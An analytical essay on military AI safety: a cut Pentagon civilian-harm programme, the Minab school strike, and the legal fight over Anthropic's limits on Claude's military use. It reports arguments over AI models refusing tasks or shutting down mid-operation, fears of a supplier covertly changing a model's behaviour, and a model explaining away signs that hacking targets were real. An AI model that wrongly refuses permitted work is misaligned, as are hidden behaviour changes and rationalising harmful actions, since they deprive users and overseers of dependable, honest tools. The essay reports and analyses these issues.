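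Some of the delay came from ordinary bad management. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified staff, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. That was also the last time the committee met. The reversal began in February 2025, when the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army separately proposed closing or greatly shrinking the Center. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the instruction. Before anyone had announced a decision, commands reassigned staff, the Center lost many of its people and leaders, and the Army stopped paying for red team instructors and for a shared database on civilian harm. (User tests had found the database unusable, so more money might not have delivered it on time.)

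The inspector general concluded that the department might not comply with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have, and asked for a plan to ensure compliance. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that no plan was necessary. He said the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and the Center still had full-time staff. He also wanted the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Joint Staff, which supports the department's most senior officers, disputed several findings and said the department continued to meet its legal duties. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance, and left both recommendations open.

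By April 2026 the secretary had not announced a decision to end or restore the programme. Colby expected a review of the policy to finish by the end of December.

A former official told the Associated Press that the deadly strike in Minab was a natural result of the cuts. The cuts stopped the Center's work on the "no-strike list", which names protected places such as schools and hospitals. But Wes Bryant, who worked at the Center, said that the list was well known to be out of date even before then, and the analyst's discovery had been lost years earlier. The error predated the cuts, but the cuts removed people whose job was to find errors like it. Nobody can say whether those people would have reached this entry in time.

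The evaluation also measures activity more than results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier asked the department to set goals for judging whether the plan improved anything, and the department refused. Even finishing the plan's 133 actions would not have proved that fewer civilians were dying. Still, the commands had practical reasons to want the programme. Their officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that misidentifying targets wastes munitions, damages alliances and prolongs conflicts.

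### Whether the strike was a safety failure

Everyone who defines safety by harm would count the children's deaths as harm. Their definitions differ on which causes count, where the system's boundary lies and how severe the harm must be.

An engineer who treats the missile as the system and looks only for malfunctions would find no safety failure in the Minab strike, since the missile apparently worked properly. Most frontier safety frameworks would not count the strike as a safety failure either, because they deal with far larger disasters. Habli's definition of AI safety covers a broad range of harms but requires AI to be a cause, so nobody can classify the strike under it until the investigation shows what part Maven played.

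Civilian harm mitigation covers the strike whatever its cause, because it starts from the people who were hurt. The systems approach of Leveson and Thomas also covers it. For Minab, the system would include the analyst, the database, the no-strike list, Maven, the last reviewers and the commander. The hazard would be an order to strike a protected building. An investigator would then ask why the analyst's discovery didn't reach the database, who was responsible for checking old entries, and how a reviewer could have learned that this entry was wrong.

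The department's safety standard could cover this kind of harm. Its definition of a mishap includes unintentional deaths, and nobody has shown that the planners meant to kill children. If a programme office treated targeting as a system with hazards, a strike on a school would fall in the catastrophic category. If one strike in 1,000 were mistaken, such strikes would probably count as frequent for a force that hits 1,000 targets in a day. The risk would then be high under the standard, and the chief acquisition official would have to accept it before operations began. At present, no official signs such an acceptance for the target list.

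A serious objection to calling such a strike a safety failure is that the vocabulary of hazards and system boundaries spreads responsibility over many people and can make a possible crime sound like a design flaw. Human Rights Watch's Sarah Yager said that the findings on Minab could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". One possible response is to follow the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them and leaves courts to decide guilt. A safety investigation of Minab could likewise help correct the target list without deciding whether anyone should stand trial, provided that a separate investigation has the power and evidence to decide that.

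## When AI suppliers limit military use

A company that sells AI to an army can forbid some uses of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would not let the US Department of Defense use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Two courts have since ruled on that decision, one in favour of Anthropic and the other in favour of the department.

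### From a contract to a ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

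Anthropic limits what customers can do with Claude in three ways:

- Training. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.
- Monitoring. On the commercial version, software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.
- A usage policy, which is part of the contract. The department's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always excluded the two disputed uses. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing this policy and can't see how the department uses the model.

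In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

A military operation abroad added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the operation. Media reports in the court record link the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that the executive's questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested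 that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the department that the company had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new wording. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

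The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the government had never publicly used the older one against a company. The designations were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. On 4 March, after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

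### Two laws and two rulings

Both laws let the department exclude a supplier of information technology, but they define "supply chain risk" differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
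| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the department, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism without giving it a chance to respond first, and that the company did not meet the older law's definition. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the second finding as meaning that a supplier that openly insists on contract restrictions is not a saboteur. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential and officials later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Her ruling struck down the designation under the older law, the wider ban on business with contractors and most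 agencies' measures against the company, but the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court's majority read the 2018 law much more broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority counted this as manipulation whatever the intention, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious changes, and so covers only deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

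The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but it disagreed with her about why the government had acted. Lin pointed out that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority replied that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and acted only when the company refused the contract term.

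The timing can't settle this, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised it in the same statement. Lin had better evidence in Michael's memorandum, which says the risk grew partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority's best evidence is that similar criticism had no consequences for a long time.

The two definitions differ over which causes count. The older law is about enemies, like most definitions of security. On the majority's reading, the newer one also covers a supplier who openly limits a product for good reasons. That reading is closer to safety engineering, where a brake that fails is a hazard whatever its designer intended. But it is also very broad, since AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology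 trade association, criticises the decision for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

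### Is Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic gave separate reasons for its two limits. It objected to autonomous weapons on engineering grounds. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He said the company based its proposals on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations.

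This claim is limited to one use of one product, as safety engineers want such claims to be. The developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer may not have seen. A general-purpose model that writes good software may still be bad at telling a soldier from a farmer with a spade.

The best evidence would be an error rate from realistic trials. Suppose an army's drones made 2,000 decisions a month about whether to attack, and society tolerated an average of one wrongful attack a year. The model could then be wrong in at most

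1 ÷ (2,000 × 12) = 1 in 24,000 decisions.

By the same reasoning as for the emergency valve, testers would need about 72,000 independent decisions without an error to support that claim with 95% confidence. The trials would have to include decoys, bad weather and people who are trying to surrender.

The break-ins of 2026 give Anthropic's claim some support. They involved no weapons, but Claude Mythos 5 readily explained away signs that its targets were real, which would be a disastrous fault in a weapon.

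The department can reasonably reply that it doesn't want unreliable weapons either. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, it should fail the tests and reviews that the directive on autonomous weapons requires, even if the contract doesn't restrict its use. This reply depends on how well the department tests and whether the supplier tells it about known faults.

A restriction based on unreliability also loses its justification once models become reliable enough. Anthropic and the department could have agreed on a test and a pass mark, and ended the restriction when a model passed. That would not have satisfied the department, which rejected any supplier's restriction on lawful use, but it would have matched the reason Anthropic gave.

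### Is mass surveillance a safety problem?

Improving a model's accuracy would not answer Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. The harm is a loss of privacy and freedom, which Guide 51 does not list. It occurs when the system works as its user intends, so a more accurate model would make it worse.

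Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible in "ways that existing law was not written to address". A rough calculation shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose an analyst needs one hour to assemble a profile of someone from records that the government may lawfully hold. Profiles of 340 million Americans would take

340,000,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 170,000 analysts

working for a full year. No agency could spare them, so the cost of labour protects people even where the law does not. A model that assembles a profile in seconds removes this protection without anybody changing the law.

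Judging this argument requires knowing what records the department may lawfully collect or buy, whether it plans to combine them, and how courts would rule on the result. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department, and accepting "all lawful uses" would have changed little for Anthropic in the short term, because the dispute was mainly about future uses.

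Anthropic also worried, more narrowly, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had asked for. That would be an ordinary malfunction, which engineers could test for. Separating this worry from the objection about rights would make the debate clearer, because the department could fix the malfunction without addressing that objection.

### When a refusal is the hazard

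The department's case also rests on the idea that a model can be unsafe because it refuses a task or shuts down. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model that refuses to translate an urgent warning could do as much damage as an air-defence computer that locks its missiles during an attack.

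Small refusal rates can matter. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, and an operation involves 500 independent requests, the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model is doing and whether a person can quickly take over.

The majority said that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The case shows that blocked requests are a real hazard, but also that the choice of version matters.

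Michael also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but Lin found no evidence for this. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. By the time of her ruling, the government no longer relied on this argument.

It relied instead on the risk that Anthropic could train the next version to behave differently without saying so, since the department can't use an old model forever. Tests with realistic prompts should expose a model that openly refuses, but they might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's lack of trust in Anthropic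 were reason enough to exclude the company. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that Claude gave some cause for concern about the supplier's reliability.

This worry applies to every supplier, though. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on distrust of the company. Better evidence would come from giving several companies' models the same military tasks and counting how often each refuses or stops.

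The disputed clause would also have done little about the hazard, because a contract's wording does not change what a model has learned to refuse and cannot stop a model during a battle. The government even told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed.

The clause matters more if the system includes people as well as software. A contractor who is unsure whether the policy allows an operation may hesitate to support it. For example, it can be unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a battery that fires automatically at crewed aircraft because they approach too fast for an officer to respond. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed having the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions. If he described the proposal accurately, it was a bad one, because a crew under attack has no time to call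 a supplier. Agreeing on the exceptions in advance would have removed much of this danger.

### Who decides what an army may do

The department's other argument was about authority. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. AFPI adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

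Khlaaf and West object to companies deciding how much risk is tolerable for the public. Their objection also applies to a company that decides which military uses are acceptable, because it too is making a public decision privately. But refusing a sale leaves the army free to buy elsewhere, whereas setting a lax risk limit exposes other people to danger.

Much therefore depends on whether the department can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that it had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal was inconvenient but not the "veto power" he accused it of seeking. "Veto power" would fit better if Claude had no adequate substitute, or if every supplier imposed the same limits. Comparing rival models on the department's own tasks would help to show which description is right.

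"Lawful" is also a lower standard than "safe". The department's own instruction on civilian harm covers harm from lawful operations, and the strike on the school in Minab shows how much harm can occur before any court establishes a crime. Congress could settle both disputed uses by passing laws on them. Such laws would meet the department's demand that public officials decide and would bind every supplier equally.

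### What other suppliers did

OpenAI signed a contract with the department soon after the talks with Anthropic failed, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He runs a competing company and had just lost the department as a customer, so his judgement needs independent support. OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its services.

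Google moved further from its original position. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed these prohibitions from its AI principles. The principles now rely on human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, a standard much closer to "all lawful uses".

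The old pledge also differed from Anthropic's limits in what it covered. Google ruled out technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, so a general-purpose model that an army later used to choose targets might not have broken the pledge. Anthropic's restrictions apply to how a product is used, whatever its main purpose. They also had more force, because the department had to negotiate a change to Anthropic's terms, while Google could change its principles by itself.

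Some OpenAI and Google staff disagreed with their companies' approach, or at least with the government's, and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. But a supplier that wants to keep such limits now has to consider the consequences. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".
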